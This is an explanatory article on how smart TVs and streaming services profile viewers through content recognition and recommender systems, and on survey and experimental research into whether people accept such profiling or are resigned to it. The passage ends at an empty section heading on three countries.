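# Public acceptance of hidden data profiling in media, and what changes when the profiling is made visible

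## How media services profile their audiences out of sight

Audience profiling uses data about people who watch, listen or read to infer their traits, tastes or what they will probably do next. Smart televisions, streaming services, social media feeds and chatbots all build such profiles. The companies behind them use the profiles for personalisation, which means changing what each person sees to match their profile. Most of this happens in software and on distant servers, and very large numbers of people keep using the services. Researchers, companies and regulators disagree over whether this continued use shows that people accept profiling, or whether they keep using the services because they don't notice it or see no way to avoid it.

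A television with an aerial used to receive a signal and send nothing back, so broadcasters estimated their audiences from panels of volunteer households. Today 82% of US households have a smart television that can take snapshots of the screen and report them, according to *Watching the Watchers*, a Northeastern University study (Mammadov, Joshi and colleagues, 2027). Companies track viewing partly to make money. The American brand Vizio made a gross loss on its devices, and its gross profit came from advertising and services, according to *Why Smart TVs Track What You Watch* (Wood, 2026).

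### One evening's viewing

The reporting software, called automatic content recognition (ACR), identifies what is on screen by matching samples of the picture or sound against a library. Suppose someone in an American household agreed to ACR while setting up the family's Samsung TV. At six o'clock one person watches the local news through an antenna. A teenager then plays a console game for an hour, the family streams a film on Netflix, and one of Samsung's own free channels runs until bedtime.

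The television samples the picture on its screen twice a second, according to *Understanding Automatic Content Recognition (ACR)* (2022), a guide for advertisers from Samsung's advertising division. The industry calls the result "glass-level" data because the software samples the picture at the last step before it reaches the viewer. It can therefore sample the picture whether it comes from an antenna, a cable box or a games console.

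The set then reduces each sample to a fingerprint, a short string of digits that a computer can quickly compare with others. These fingerprints must still match after small changes to the picture. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) describes a "soft" hash that does this by shrinking the image to a coarse version and computing the string from that, so a slightly edited copy still gives the same result. A simple version would divide a frame into an eight-by-eight grid and write 1 for every square brighter than the frame's average and 0 for the rest. Adding a channel logo in one corner would leave most of the 64 digits unchanged.

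Samsung describes this step differently depending on the audience. It told advertisers that its TVs take "screenshots", but its support page for viewers refers to "unique signatures" and says that Samsung does not record or watch what is on the screen. In November 2026, Samsung told The Verge that it does not capture or store screenshots, as the anoni.net community (2026) reports in *Automatic content recognition on smart TVs and manufacturers' answers to 17 questions*. Most of these statements are compatible if the TV discards each image after making a fingerprint from it. Nobody can rebuild the picture from the fingerprint, as *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) explains, but the fingerprint is enough to identify the programme. LG's accounts are harder to reconcile. LG told The Verge that its ACR uses only sound, but its earlier documentation described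 capturing frames every 10 milliseconds.

The set then sends its fingerprints over the internet. Anselmi, Callejo and colleagues (2024), in *Watching TV with the Second-Party*, recorded the network traffic of Samsung and LG televisions in Britain and the United States. The Samsung set contacted its recognition server about once a minute and the LG set every 15 seconds. The researchers infer that the sets store fingerprints and send them in batches. At Samsung's stated rate, a batch would hold about 120 fingerprints. The researchers could not read the messages, but the Northeastern team later saw some such messages through a security flaw in Vidaa, an operating system on Hisense and Toshiba sets. According to the anoni.net community, each message carried an audio fingerprint, the input in use and an identifier for the television that the owner cannot reset.

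The server compares each sample fingerprint with a library of reference fingerprints. The company running the service has already computed these from broadcast feeds, streaming programmes and advertisements, as Rijo (2026) explains in *ACR*, a trade-press guide. When a sample matches, the server records it in a viewing log, which holds a device identifier, an internet (IP) address, the names of programmes and the times they were on.

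For the household above, the log would include the news, the console game and the free channel, but not the film. In Britain, it would omit the free channel too. Anselmi and colleagues found heavy ACR traffic when a set showed antenna broadcasts or served as a display for a laptop or console. In an hour of antenna viewing in Britain, the LG set exchanged about 4,760 kilobytes with its recognition server. With Netflix or YouTube running, it exchanged about 264, the same as when it was idle on its home page. Netflix keeps its own record of the film, which may be left out of the set's log for copyright reasons or because Netflix wants sole control over measuring its audience.

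A log of this kind first reveals a viewer's routine. Yash Vekaria, who co-wrote the 2024 study, told ScienceBlog that matches over time could show that someone watches American football in the morning and news in the afternoon. To profile the household, companies add data from other sources, usually linked by IP address. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, described how this worked at Vizio in its *Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Equitable and Monetary Relief* (2017). Vizio passed IP addresses to a data aggregator, which identified the household and gave buyers of the viewing data details such as age, sex, income, education, marital status and home value. Vizio's contracts barred the buyers from identifying anyone by name. Samsung does something similar on a larger scale. Since December 2023, it has offered advertisers consumer data from the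 credit bureau Experian alongside viewing data from more than 73 million American sets.

### Predicting a taste and inferring a trait

Content filtering means selecting and ranking the items a person sees, such as the programmes on a home screen, and is usually done by a recommender system. *Experiencing the Future Mundane* (Crabtree, Lodge and colleagues, 2024) describes two approaches. A content-based system recommends programmes similar to those the viewer has already watched, while a collaborative system draws on the viewing histories of people with similar habits.

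The invented example in the table shows how the borrowing works. Each number is how many of a programme's last ten broadcasts the viewer watched. Dev's last cell is empty because his service has only just acquired the crime drama.

| Viewer | News | Football | Baking contest | Pre-school cartoon | Crime drama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 8 | 1 | 7 | 9 | 8 |
| Ben | 3 | 9 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Chloe | 4 | 3 | 9 | 7 | 6 |
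| Dev | 7 | 1 | 8 | 8 | ? |

Start with how far each of the others is from Dev on the four programmes they share. Dev and Ana differ by 1, 0, 1 and 1, an average gap of 0.75. The average gap is 6.75 for Ben and 1.75 for Chloe. Now turn each gap into a weight, so that closer viewers count for more. One simple rule is to divide 1 by (1 + gap), which gives Ana 0.57, Ben 0.13 and Chloe 0.36. The prediction for Dev is the weighted average of their crime-drama figures:

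(0.57 × 8 + 0.13 × 2 + 0.36 × 6) ÷ (0.57 + 0.13 + 0.36) ≈ 6.6

A plain average would have given 5.3. The service predicts that Dev will watch six or seven of every ten episodes and moves the drama up his screen. Real systems have millions of rows and learn their own measures of similarity, but they rely on the same assumption that people who agreed before will agree again.

The service can also use the same table to infer something Dev never mentioned. Suppose Ana and Chloe said when they signed up that they live with a small child, and Ben said he does not. Those answers are stated data. If the service records them as 1 for Ana, 0 for Ben and 1 for Chloe, and uses them in place of the crime-drama figures, the sum is 0.88. The service now holds an inferred datum about Dev, which is that he probably has a small child at home.

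Dev may not have a young child of his own. He could be a childminder, or a grandfather with visitors on Saturdays, and 0.88 is a score from a crude rule, so nobody should read it as an 88% chance. A television log is also less reliable because it combines the viewing of everyone who uses the set. Still, an advertiser selling nappies can be wrong about Dev and only needs a list of households that are more likely to buy them than households picked at random.

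Dev can do little about this. He can decline to answer a question about children, but the inference came from his viewing and from other people's answers. The same method can be used to estimate any trait that correlates with viewing habits, provided some viewers have disclosed it or a data company has supplied it for them. The testing site RTINGS, in *Testing Smart TV Tracking*, says ACR profiles can support inferences about interests, lifestyle and likely purchases, among other things. Texas has alleged in lawsuits that television makers' profiles extend to politics, religion, health and sexual orientation (iClarified, 2026). Whether or not the companies do this, the calculation could be run on those traits, though the results might not be accurate.

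### Three uses of a profile

The most familiar use of audience profiles is to recommend what to watch. Every streaming service shows a row of suggestions. According to Consumer Reports, televisions on sale in 2026 also build a separate home screen for each household member.

Advertising pays for ACR, and advertisers use it for much more than choosing which commercial to show. Samsung Ads' *Custom Content* (2023) explains how advertisers can register their own clips on Samsung's recognition servers and build audiences from the households that saw them. A companion sales sheet, *TV Ad Retargeting*, offers to reach people on their phones, tablets and computers based on whether they saw or missed a television commercial. In one case from the 2022 guide, a retailer learned that its back-to-school commercials on broadcast television were missing about 65% of homes with a Samsung smart TV. Samsung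 then advertised to the homes that had not seen them and reached 600,000 more households. Other buyers want measurement or attribution, which means checking whether a household that saw a commercial later visited the website or bought something.

A profile can also change the programme itself. Adaptive media are programmes whose content varies with data about the audience, and most designs for them use object-based media. The producer stores the programme in pieces instead of as one fixed file, and software assembles them at the moment of viewing. A documentary about a flood might exist as sixty clips with two narrations and several scores. The producer also maps the permitted sequences in a narrative graph, which might specify that the dam must burst before the rescue. One scheme that Crabtree and colleagues quote lists all the pieces that could logically come next, sorts them by their distance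 through the graph, and picks one at random, using a bell-shaped probability curve. The resulting story can be coherent whether the viewer has ten minutes or an hour.

Netflix has already released simpler programmes that vary with the viewer's own choices. In *Bandersnatch* (2018), viewers chose what the hero did at each turn, and one fan calculated that watching it could take 90 minutes or 46.5 hours, depending on how many side paths a viewer explored. Viewers can watch the eight episodes of *Kaleidoscope*, a later series, in any of 40,320 orders. In the adaptive media that Crabtree and colleagues study, software would make the choices instead, using personal data, and researchers have explored using a viewer's emotional state as one input. As of 2024, commercial versions had been slow to arrive because broadcasters lacked the tools and the method fitted badly into existing production.

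Audiences can notice less when a film is adapted to them than when titles are recommended to them. A viewer who dislikes a recommendation can scroll past it to the other titles on the menu, but someone watching an adapted film can't see the discarded scenes and may learn that another version exists only by talking to someone who saw it.

### Hidden, and merely unnoticed

A media experience relies on an infrastructure of sensors, data flows, models and companies. This infrastructure can be invisible for two unrelated reasons.

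Some of this profiling is physically out of sight. Automatic content recognition (ACR) runs inside the television's operating system, the traffic is mostly encrypted, and the matching happens in a data centre, so the owner can't detect the profiling by examining the set. Specialists who record the traffic can find out only somewhat more. Anselmi and colleagues had to identify the recognition servers by looking for "acr" in their addresses, then check that those servers behaved as expected.

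Other parts are in plain view, but people stop noticing them. Examples include the row of suggestions on the home screen and the consent page someone clicked through on the day the television arrived. Crabtree and colleagues use the concept of a background expectancy, an assumption about how an everyday activity works that goes unspoken until something violates it. The concept comes from ethnomethodology, a branch of sociology that studies how people conduct ordinary life. People who order goods online, for example, expect a delivery and see no reason to discuss it. One such assumption about television is that information only comes into the living room and doesn't go out. The FTC reasoned similarly in 2017 when it argued that consumers had no reason to expect Vizio's televisions to track them second by second.

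These problems call for different remedies. Publishing a list of recognition servers would reveal something hidden, but it wouldn't help with a consent page the owner has already seen and forgotten. Both problems can also occur together. On older Vizio sets, the switch for ACR was in the settings menu, where anyone could find it, but it was called "Smart Interactivity". Its description mentioned programme offers and suggestions but not the collection of viewing data.

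### What it means to accept profiling

Suppose Dev finds out about all this and keeps his television as it is. Several quite different states of mind would explain that.

Dev may accept it. *Acceptance* means being willing to let a practice continue when one knows about it and could refuse. Both conditions are necessary, because Dev has no attitude to the inference about a child before he hears of it, and if refusing meant giving up television, his staying would be weak evidence that he was willing.

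Or Dev may object and leave ACR on anyway, because he likes the recommendations or doesn't want to go through the settings menu. That is *tolerance*, which means putting up with something one dislikes and could refuse, because refusing does not seem worth the effort or the loss of benefits. *Resignation* means going along with something one objects to because resistance seems useless. In that case, Dev assumes that if the television stops collecting the data, his phone or his broadband provider will carry on. An easier opt-out with fewer drawbacks should change a tolerant viewer's behaviour, but it may do nothing for a resigned viewer, who doubts that opting out has any effect.

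*Trust* and *comfort* are also different. Trust is a belief about somebody, in this case that Samsung will handle the log as it promised, although Dev cannot check. Comfort is a feeling, the absence of unease while he watches. Dev can trust a public broadcaster completely and still not want it to alter his documentaries. He can also accept ACR despite distrusting Samsung, because he thinks his viewing is too dull to hurt him. Last month, before he had heard of any of this, he was comfortable.

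A figure for one of these is therefore poor evidence for another, though the industry's own numbers make them easy to confuse. LG's advertising arm counts more than 33 million "opted-in" sets in the United States, Rijo reports. That number records agreements on a screen and doesn't distinguish owners who read the text and were content from those who wanted to get to the picture. Samsung Ads surveyed 750 Canadian smart-TV owners in 2022 and found that 80% would be interested in smart recommendations, but people can be interested in a service whatever they think of the sampling that feeds it. Continued use is weaker evidence still, since people who accept the sampling, tolerate it, are resigned to it or don't know about it all keep watching. To measure acceptance, researchers have to make sure people know what the set is doing, give them a way to refuse that they can afford and believe will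 work, and then see what they choose and ask them why.

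## Do people trade their data willingly or give in?

People tell pollsters that they dislike profiling but keep using the services that do it. In a 2019 Pew Research Center survey, cited in *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer* (Cofone, 2026), 81% of Americans thought the risks of companies' data collection outweighed the benefits. Pew's *How Americans View Data Privacy* (2023) found that most were still worried about how companies used their data and felt they had little control over it. Yet most American households own a smart television. Researchers call this mismatch between stated concern and behaviour the *privacy paradox*.

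People may accept profiling as a trade. They would rather keep their data to themselves, but they want cheap televisions and good recommendations more. Or they may have given in, and would refuse if they thought refusing would work. Only people who make the trade have given the company a kind of permission.

### The case for a fair exchange

Under the *privacy calculus*, people disclose information when they expect the benefit to be greater than the risk. Suppose Dev, the viewer whose television guessed that he had a small child, thinks his recommendations are worth $2 a month. He also thinks there is a 1% chance each month that someone will misuse his viewing log, and he would pay $100 to prevent that. The risk costs him 0.01 × $100 = $1 a month, which is less than the benefit, so he leaves ACR on. He can dislike the sampling and still think the trade is worthwhile.

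Economists have used this to argue against government intervention. Cofone quotes George Stigler, who argued in 1980 that governments have no reason to protect one party to a voluntary transaction as long as the usual conditions of competition hold. People differ in how much privacy they want, and Stigler held that the market would find the right amount of disclosure for each.

The fair-exchange view also rests on doubts about polls, because people can say they want more privacy without saying what they would give up to get it. The Progress & Freedom Foundation, an American think tank, contrasted polls with real choices in *Privacy Polls v. Real-World Trade-Offs*, on the website CircleID. It was replying to a telephone poll in which 66% of adults did not want marketers to tailor advertisements to their interests. Marketers often make the same point with their own surveys. The advertising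 network McCann found that 71% of people worried about how much online stores knew about them, but that 65% would share their data if they understood the benefit.

Televisions are the most concrete example of the exchange. In 2024 Walmart completed its $2.3 billion purchase of Vizio, which made its profit from advertising and services, not from its sets. In 2026 Fox agreed to buy the streaming company Roku for a reported $22 billion, partly for its advertising platform and access to millions of connected households, according to *Why Smart TVs Track What You Watch*.

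A buyer could benefit from this. In an invented example, a set costs $310 to make and the manufacturer expects $50 of advertising income over its life. The manufacturer can sell the set for $280 and still make $20, while a rival that collected no data would have to charge at least $310 to avoid a loss. If manufacturers compete on price, buyers get much of the advertising money back as a discount.

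But Dev can't choose between the two prices. He pays $280 whether he accepts or declines ACR during set-up, so if he were only weighing gains against losses, he would take the discount and turn ACR off. Low hardware prices are therefore a much better explanation for why manufacturers want viewing data than for why owners leave the collection running. Owners who refuse can lose features, though, as some sets in the RTINGS tests withdrew smart functions from people who opted out. That does look like a trade, although *Why Smart TVs Track What You Watch* also argues that nobody clearly tells most buyers about it.

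### What people accept for their data

Experiments are better evidence than market prices because the researcher controls what people get in return. *The Digital Privacy Paradox and Choice Architecture* (Athey, Catalini and colleagues, 2026) describes the best known, a field experiment built into the launch of a digital wallet at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Price (2017), in *Today's paradox of privacy*, puts the number of students at more than 3,000. Students who had said they cared about privacy gave up their friends' contact details for free pizza. Susan Athey concluded in the World Economic Forum's *Would you give up your friend's privacy for pizza?* (2017) that people seem unwilling to take "even very small actions to preserve their privacy".

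Cofone reviews older studies with similar results. In one, nearly 90% of respondents said they were highly concerned about privacy, and almost 90% agreed to give their full name and address for a loyalty card, even though the data might become public. In another, shoppers chose between two otherwise identical stores, one of which asked for more sensitive information. They tended to buy from whichever was cheaper, and when the prices were equal they showed no preference.

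That last result is hard to dismiss, because when privacy costs nothing extra, someone who cares about it even slightly ought to choose the store that asks for less data. Perhaps the shoppers didn't care, or didn't believe that their choice of store would affect them.

The MIT experiment also produced two results that are hard to reconcile with the fair-exchange theory. The wallets were listed in random order, and the small effort of looking further down the list affected which one students chose. Students also gave up data more readily after reading reassuring information that was irrelevant to their privacy. Because something as arbitrary as list order could affect their choices, those choices are weak evidence of how much privacy they wanted.

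Cofone ran an experiment to find out why people give data away so cheaply. He paid 357 Americans in Starbucks vouchers to take a short survey. They could take $5 and keep their answers private, or take $7 and let a promotional website publish their name and favourite Starbucks drink. They could also decide a week later, when an email would tell them more about the website. Everyone received the voucher on the same later date, whenever they decided. One group could wait for free, a second lost $1 by waiting, and a third lost $1 by deciding at once.

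| Group | Private voucher now | Disclosure voucher now | Decide in a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty (119 people) | 25% | 53% | 22% |
| Waiting costs $1 (118) | 20% | 65% | 14% |
| Deciding now costs $1 (120) | 10% | 29% | 61% |

The penalties were meant to separate two motives. People who know they will give in to temptation should pay to commit themselves to privacy in advance, while people who are unsure of the risk should pay to wait for more information. In the experiment, 14% paid to wait and 10% paid to commit themselves. Cofone gives more weight to the differences between groups, particularly the rise from 22% to 61% in the share who waited when deciding immediately was more expensive. He concludes that people disclose because they can't tell what the risk is.

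The evidence only weakly supports this conclusion. The difference between 14% and 10% is just five people, 17 versus 12. In the group where most people waited, they earned an extra dollar for waiting, so many of them may have waited only for the money.

More usefully, the same table shows that a quarter of the people who faced no penalty gave up $2 to keep their name and a coffee order off an obscure website, even though disclosing them would have been almost harmless. Of those who would lose $1 by deciding at once, 39% did so anyway, apparently to avoid dealing with another email. If people will give up $1 to avoid a minor chore, an experiment with a $2 reward measures their patience as well as their attitude to privacy.

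### Why a low price is weak evidence of a low value

In *The Myth of the Privacy Paradox*, the legal scholar Daniel Solove (2021) objects to inferring how much people value privacy from how they behave, which he calls the "behavior valuation argument". He argues that people in these studies make a decision about risk in one narrow setting, while the attitudes they report to pollsters are about privacy in general, so the two do not contradict each other. A participant who lets a website publish a coffee order has judged that this disclosure is unlikely to hurt. That decision does not show what the participant would charge for a year of viewing history, or whether they want laws that protect it.

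Solove also rejects the "behavior distortion argument", which holds that people value privacy but biases and manipulation distort their behaviour. He thinks both sides are trying to explain a paradox that doesn't exist.

The prices people put on privacy support him because they vary so much. In one experiment that Cofone reviews, people wanted over five times as much money to let their information become public as they would pay to keep it private. For other goods the ratio is typically about three. In a related survey, most people in one group would not pay even a dollar to avoid behavioural advertising, and most people in another would not accept a dollar to allow it. A company that collects data by default could use the first group to argue that most people value privacy at less than a dollar, while a regulator could use the second to argue that they value it at more.

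The experiments show that people don't always put protecting their data first. They don't establish what price people put on it, and they hardly apply to a television that has collected data for years before its owner thinks about it. The article *Breaking the Privacy Paradox* also argues that treating disclosure as proof that people don't care about privacy gives companies licence to act against their customers' interests.

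### Counting the resigned

If behaviour can't show whether people trade their data willingly or give in, researchers can ask them, as Turow, Hennessy and Draper (2015) did for *The Tradeoff Fallacy*. In February and March 2015, interviewers telephoned 1,506 American internet users and asked whether they agreed with a series of statements. Two of the statements together tested for resignation. One was "I want to have control over what marketers can learn about me online", and the other was that the respondent had "come to accept" having little control over it. The interviewers mixed these with other statements so that respondents wouldn't notice the connection. 84% agreed with the first, 65% with the second, and 58% with both, and Turow and his co-authors counted those who agreed with both as resigned.

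To find out who trades their data willingly, researchers asked people whether three exchanges were fair. In one, a company gives a discount and collects information without the customer's knowledge. In another, a store offers free Wi-Fi and monitors what shoppers do online. In the third, a store builds a picture of a customer to improve its service. Only 4% of people approved of all three. On a looser measure, which averaged each person's answers, 21% supported trade-offs.

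These figures exaggerate the hostility a little. The discount deal that 91% of people rejected involved secrecy. When asked about better service, 42% approved. A person can think it fair for a shop to use their data and still object if the shop does it secretly.

The survey then asked whether respondents would let their usual supermarket record all their purchases in return for discounts, and this time 43% said yes. Interviewers next named things the supermarket might infer from those purchases. Acceptance fell to 33% for whether the shopper bought low-fat food, 27% for whether they had children, 21% for the family's health and 19% for race or ethnicity, although the supermarket would be recording the same purchases in every case. Many of those who first said yes had evidently not taken these inferences into account, which makes it hard to treat their answer as an informed trade.

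Among those who took the original deal, 57% were resigned and 32% supported trade-offs. Turow and colleagues inferred that people who hand over data are more likely to be resigned than to be making a cost-benefit decision.

Resignation doesn't explain why people accept the deal. Resigned people made up 57% of those who accepted and 58% of everyone in the survey, so they were no more likely than others to accept. Thinking the deal was fair did predict acceptance. The report gives a correlation with acceptance of 0.56 for support for trade-offs, compared with −0.01 for resignation.

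Responses had changed somewhat by autumn 2022, when Turow, Lelkes and colleagues surveyed 2,014 adults, mostly online, for *Americans Can't Consent to Companies' Use of Their Data* (2023). The last two rows of the table are calculated from the published percentages above them.

| | 2015 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Resigned, among all respondents | 58% | 74% |
| Accepted the supermarket deal | 43% | 47% |
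| Resigned, among those who accepted | 57% | 81% |
| Acceptance rate of resigned people | 42% | 51% |
| Acceptance rate of everyone else | 44% | 34% |

In 2022, resigned people were more likely to hand over their data, as the resignation view predicts, but this doesn't prove that resignation was the reason. Resignation was also more common among richer and better-educated Americans, who may shop differently from others. The two surveys also aren't perfectly comparable. One used the telephone and the other mostly the web. The 2022 results also list the key statement with "come to believe" instead of "come to accept", and a person can believe that they have little control without having accepted it.

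The 2022 figures also show that the test doesn't sort people into separate groups. Of those who took the supermarket deal, 81% were resigned and 50% believed in trade-offs. These add up to 131%, so at least 31% were both. Someone can think a loyalty card is a good deal and still wish they had more say over what marketers learn about them.

Defenders of the fair-exchange view can extend this argument by comparing data to petrol. Almost everyone would like more control over the price of petrol and accepts that they have little. By the two-statement test, they are resigned to petrol prices, but they buy petrol willingly and would be annoyed if the station closed. Likewise, people who agree that they have lost control over their data wouldn't necessarily refuse to share it if they regained control.

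It would be a mistake to throw out the surveys on this ground, however.

In the 2022 survey, 46% agreed that it makes no difference whether they try to protect their data online, a stricter statement that comes closer to real resignation. That is far below 74%, but still close to half the country's adults.

### Where resignation might come from

Draper and Turow (2019), in *The corporate cultivation of digital resignation*, argue that companies' routine practices encourage people to feel helpless about their data. They regard this digital resignation as a rational response to surveillance. On this account, companies benefit because customers who expect to fail don't try to protect their data.

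Many television practices fit the argument that confusing practices cause resignation, such as Vizio's vague label for its ACR switch. *Why Smart TVs Track What You Watch* lists unfamiliar terms, broad agreements and settings that are hard to find. The phrase "privacy policy" also misleads people. In 2022, only 44% of Americans knew that a site with such a policy may share their information without permission. But these examples don't establish that the practices cause resignation. That would require evidence that customers of companies with clear and effective controls feel less helpless than other companies' customers.

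Whatever its cause, resignation matters legally because American and European rules both rely heavily on consent. Turow and colleagues borrow a definition from medical research ethics, which requires that people understand what they are agreeing to and are free to refuse. They tested understanding with 17 true-or-false statements about data practices and the rules that govern them. Seventy-seven percent of the 2,014 respondents got nine or fewer right, and only one earned an A. Combining these results with the resignation test, the researchers found that only 5% of Americans passed the quiz and were not resigned. They conclude that informed consent on a large scale is a myth.

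The quiz is a harsh standard because it includes questions about airline prices and police use of facial recognition, which a viewer could get wrong while understanding their own television well. But even on the one question about televisions, only 55% knew that a smart TV can help advertisers send an advert to a viewer's phone based on the show they are watching.

The surveys give little evidence that learning more makes people feel less helpless. In 2015, the people who knew most about marketing practices were more likely to be resigned and more likely to accept the supermarket's offer. In 2022, 84% of people with education beyond a bachelor's degree were resigned, compared with 70% of those with no more than a high school education. Neither survey followed people as they learned, so knowledge may not be the cause. If it is, showing viewers how profiling works could leave them better informed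 but no more inclined to refuse.

### What the newer studies measure

Research in 2025 and 2026 has produced more concepts than agreed ways to measure them. *Privacy cynicism* covers mistrust, uncertainty, powerlessness and resignation towards the institutions that handle data. *Data disaffection* (Grover, Widera and Ananny, 2025) describes how institutions and shared feelings lead people to accept data collection as inevitable. *When the Future Feels Foreclosed* (Siebold, Witschas and Mühlhoff, 2026) coins the term "AI resignation" to describe young people who experience AI as an overpowering force they can't influence.

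The measurement problem is clearest in Wang, Dienlin and Metzger (2026), *Disentangling the Paradox of the Privacy Paradox on Social Media*. They surveyed 1,398 American social media users and matched each kind of worry with the corresponding kind of protection. For example, they paired worry about companies and governments with steps such as avoiding posts that the authorities might find problematic. With worries and protections matched, they found no privacy paradox, as people who worried more also protected themselves more. The link was modest. Someone one standard deviation more worried about companies and governments scored about a quarter of a standard deviation higher on protection.

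The researchers expected cynicism to weaken the link between worry and protective behavior, since people who think protection is futile shouldn't bother with it however worried they are. Instead, the link was slightly stronger among cynical people. An earlier study using the same cynicism scale had found the opposite.

This is probably because of the scale, which measures whether people say they lack the motivation to protect their privacy. Those who scored high on it were a little less worried than average and more confident that they could protect themselves, which sounds like contentment. By contrast, people count as resigned on the two-statement test only if they say they want control. A person who scores high on one measure may well score low on the other, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that researchers don't agree on which to use.

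Interviews and users' own comments have been better than survey scales at separating people who trade their data willingly from those who give in. *Understanding Users' Security and Privacy Concerns and Attitudes Towards Conversational AI Platforms* (2025) sorts chatbot users into four groups. Cautious users take precautions, and inquisitive users try to find out how companies use their data. Privacy-dismissive users put convenience first, much as the fair-exchange view would predict. Resigned users think resistance is futile, and one of them wrote, "At some point, I gave up."

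A single survey can't detect how people's attitudes change over time. *From Neglect to Resignation* (2026) followed the same mobile users as the technology around them changed. Some first accepted data collection because the phone did what they wanted, then grew watchful, and became resigned when the systems seemed to outgrow the controls they had. If this is common, some users who are now resigned once traded their data willingly, and a company can't rely on an agreement from years ago as evidence of what its customers want now.

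People rarely give up completely, though. A 2017 survey of 1,008 people in Germany, summarised by Grant (2021), found that they did not see privacy protection as entirely futile. *Examining Canadian Smart Home Technology Users' Perceptions of Privacy, Risks, Safety* describes resignation alongside a strong desire for convenience, often among people who underestimate how much data their devices collect.

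### Telling a trader from a resigned viewer

The two explanations are closer than their supporters suggest, and a small change to the privacy calculus brings this out. Dev's original sum assumed that turning ACR off would remove the whole risk. Suppose he thinks it would remove only a fraction of it, *e*, because his phone and his broadband provider will go on collecting. He then leaves ACR on whenever

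benefit + bother of refusing > *e* × expected harm.

A viewer might value recommendations at $2 a month and expect $6 of harm from profiling, leaving aside for now the effort of refusing. If she thinks refusing would remove the whole risk, she compares $2 with $6 and turns ACR off. If she thinks it would remove a tenth of the risk, she compares $2 with 60 cents and leaves ACR on. If she thinks it would remove none (*e* = 0), she leaves ACR on for any benefit, however small. That is resignation, and it follows from the same calculation as a willing trade, which is why Draper and Turow can call it rational.

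Dev's benefit from ACR is $2 and his expected harm is $1, so he leaves it on even if he is certain that refusing would work. He and this viewer behave identically, and both might tell a pollster that they want more control. Their behavior would differ only if their beliefs about refusing changed.

An experiment could help distinguish people who trade their data willingly from those who have given in. Researchers would explain ACR to a group of TV owners, check that they understood it, and give them all an easy, one-button way to refuse. A random half would also get proof that refusing works, such as an independent laboratory's confirmation that the TV has stopped sending fingerprints and that the company has deleted the old ones. If many more people refused in that half, the extra refusals would come from people who had thought refusing was pointless. Separately, the researchers could pay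 some owners a few dollars a month to leave ACR on. The money would sway people who were close to undecided about the trade, but not those who thought refusing was pointless, because they would have left ACR on anyway.

Two earlier studies cited by Wang and colleagues give some reason to expect the proof to matter. In both, people's belief that protective measures work predicted whether they protected themselves or withdrew, while their confidence in their own skill did not. Even with the proof, a viewer who expects her phone to collect whatever the television doesn't will see little point in refusing, so the researchers would also have to ask her how much of the profiling she thinks the button stops.

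## Acceptance depends on which data is used and for what

In the 2015 supermarket survey, acceptance of purchase tracking fell by more than half when interviewers said that the store might infer a shopper's race or ethnicity. Answers to a general question about profiling don't show differences like this, because respondents have to imagine a case, and one may picture film suggestions while another pictures a stranger reading their messages. Some researchers therefore ask which uses of which data people accept, because they think it is a mistake to ask whether people accept profiling.

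### Contextual integrity

The main theory behind this approach is *contextual integrity*. Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, defines privacy as the appropriate flow of personal information rather than as secrecy, so sharing information isn't wrong in itself. Each area of life, such as medicine or education, has norms about who may pass on what to whom, and a flow that breaks them violates privacy. *Privacy*, part of the social research textbook *Bit by Bit*, gives the example that many patients wouldn't mind their doctor sharing their medical records with another doctor but would object to their doctor selling them to a marketing company.

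Nissenbaum describes a flow of information by five parameters: the subject (the person the information is about), the sender, the recipient, the type of information, and the terms on which it passes, which she calls the transmission principle. Transmission principles include consent, confidentiality, sale, legal compulsion and reciprocity. For example, someone walking down a street can see the people who see them, but a person on camera can't see who is watching, so adding a camera changes the terms even though the street is just as public.

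The table applies the five parameters to Dev, the invented viewer from earlier, and two things that could happen to his viewing history.

| | History stays in the recommender | History sold to an insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Dev | Dev |
| Sender | Dev's television | The streaming service |
| Recipient | The streaming service | A health insurer |
| Type of information | Programmes watched, and when | Programmes watched, and when |
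| Terms | The service uses it only to suggest programmes | The service sells it without asking Dev |

Both columns involve the same viewing history, so the information is equally sensitive in each. Under the theory, they differ because the sender, the recipient and the terms have all changed.

A changed flow isn't automatically wrong, since many new flows are useful. Nissenbaum judges it by the interests of those affected, by ethical and political values, and by the purposes of the area of life it belongs to. In her medical example, patients who fear that their records will reach the wrong people may lie to their doctors or stay away, which defeats the purpose of medicine. The same argument counts against the insurer, because if viewers thought that a documentary about depression could raise their premiums, some would avoid it, and television would inform them less well.

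The insurer would want the log because it could infer facts about Dev's health from it. Nissenbaum describes data as a food chain in which companies derive richer facts from simpler ones, and she asks whether the norms for the simpler facts are enough to govern the richer ones. Under her parameters they shouldn't be, because a health condition is a different type of information from a list of programmes. She finds the bottom of the chain harder, because raw signals such as mouse clicks have no obvious meaning and so no norm covers them. The fingerprints a television sends for ACR raise a similar problem, because they mean nothing to a viewer until a server matches them to a programme.

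Her list also has no separate entry for what the recipient does with the data. The computer scientist Anupam Datta has urged her to add *use* as a sixth parameter. She is increasingly persuaded, because a company that isn't allowed to receive certain data can take over the firm that holds it. This could matter for television after Walmart's purchase of Vizio, since a retailer that owns a television maker may not need to buy viewing data.

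Critics may find the theory too conservative because it starts by presuming that established norms are right, even though a practice can become established because it suits powerful companies. Nissenbaum accepts that this can happen and hopes her method of evaluation will expose such norms. The problem is serious for television. ACR would plainly have broken a norm when sets only received signals, but someone who grew up with smart televisions may expect it. If expectations alone determined what was appropriate, companies could make profiling appropriate by doing it for long enough.

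Researchers can ask separately what people expect and what they find acceptable. Malkin, Bernd and colleagues did this in a November 2016 survey of 591 American internet users, reported in *What Can't Data Be Used For?* (2018). They randomly assigned each person one smart-TV feature, such as voice commands, gesture control or recommendations from viewing history (109 people). They then asked how likely various parties were to get the data, and how acceptable that would be.

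Viewing history was the only type of data that most people found acceptable for any of these parties to receive, and only for television networks and cable providers. Across all the features, people objected most to hackers and financial companies. The researchers did not ask about insurers specifically, but the result suggests that people would answer very differently about Dev's two columns. Many respondents expected others to get the data even though they found this unacceptable, which Malkin and colleagues took as a sign of resignation. In *Understanding User Privacy Concerns of Shared Smart TVs* (2025), 22 smart-TV users similarly told interviewers that they were uncomfortable with how companies handled their information but felt forced to accept it.

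### What people accept in three countries

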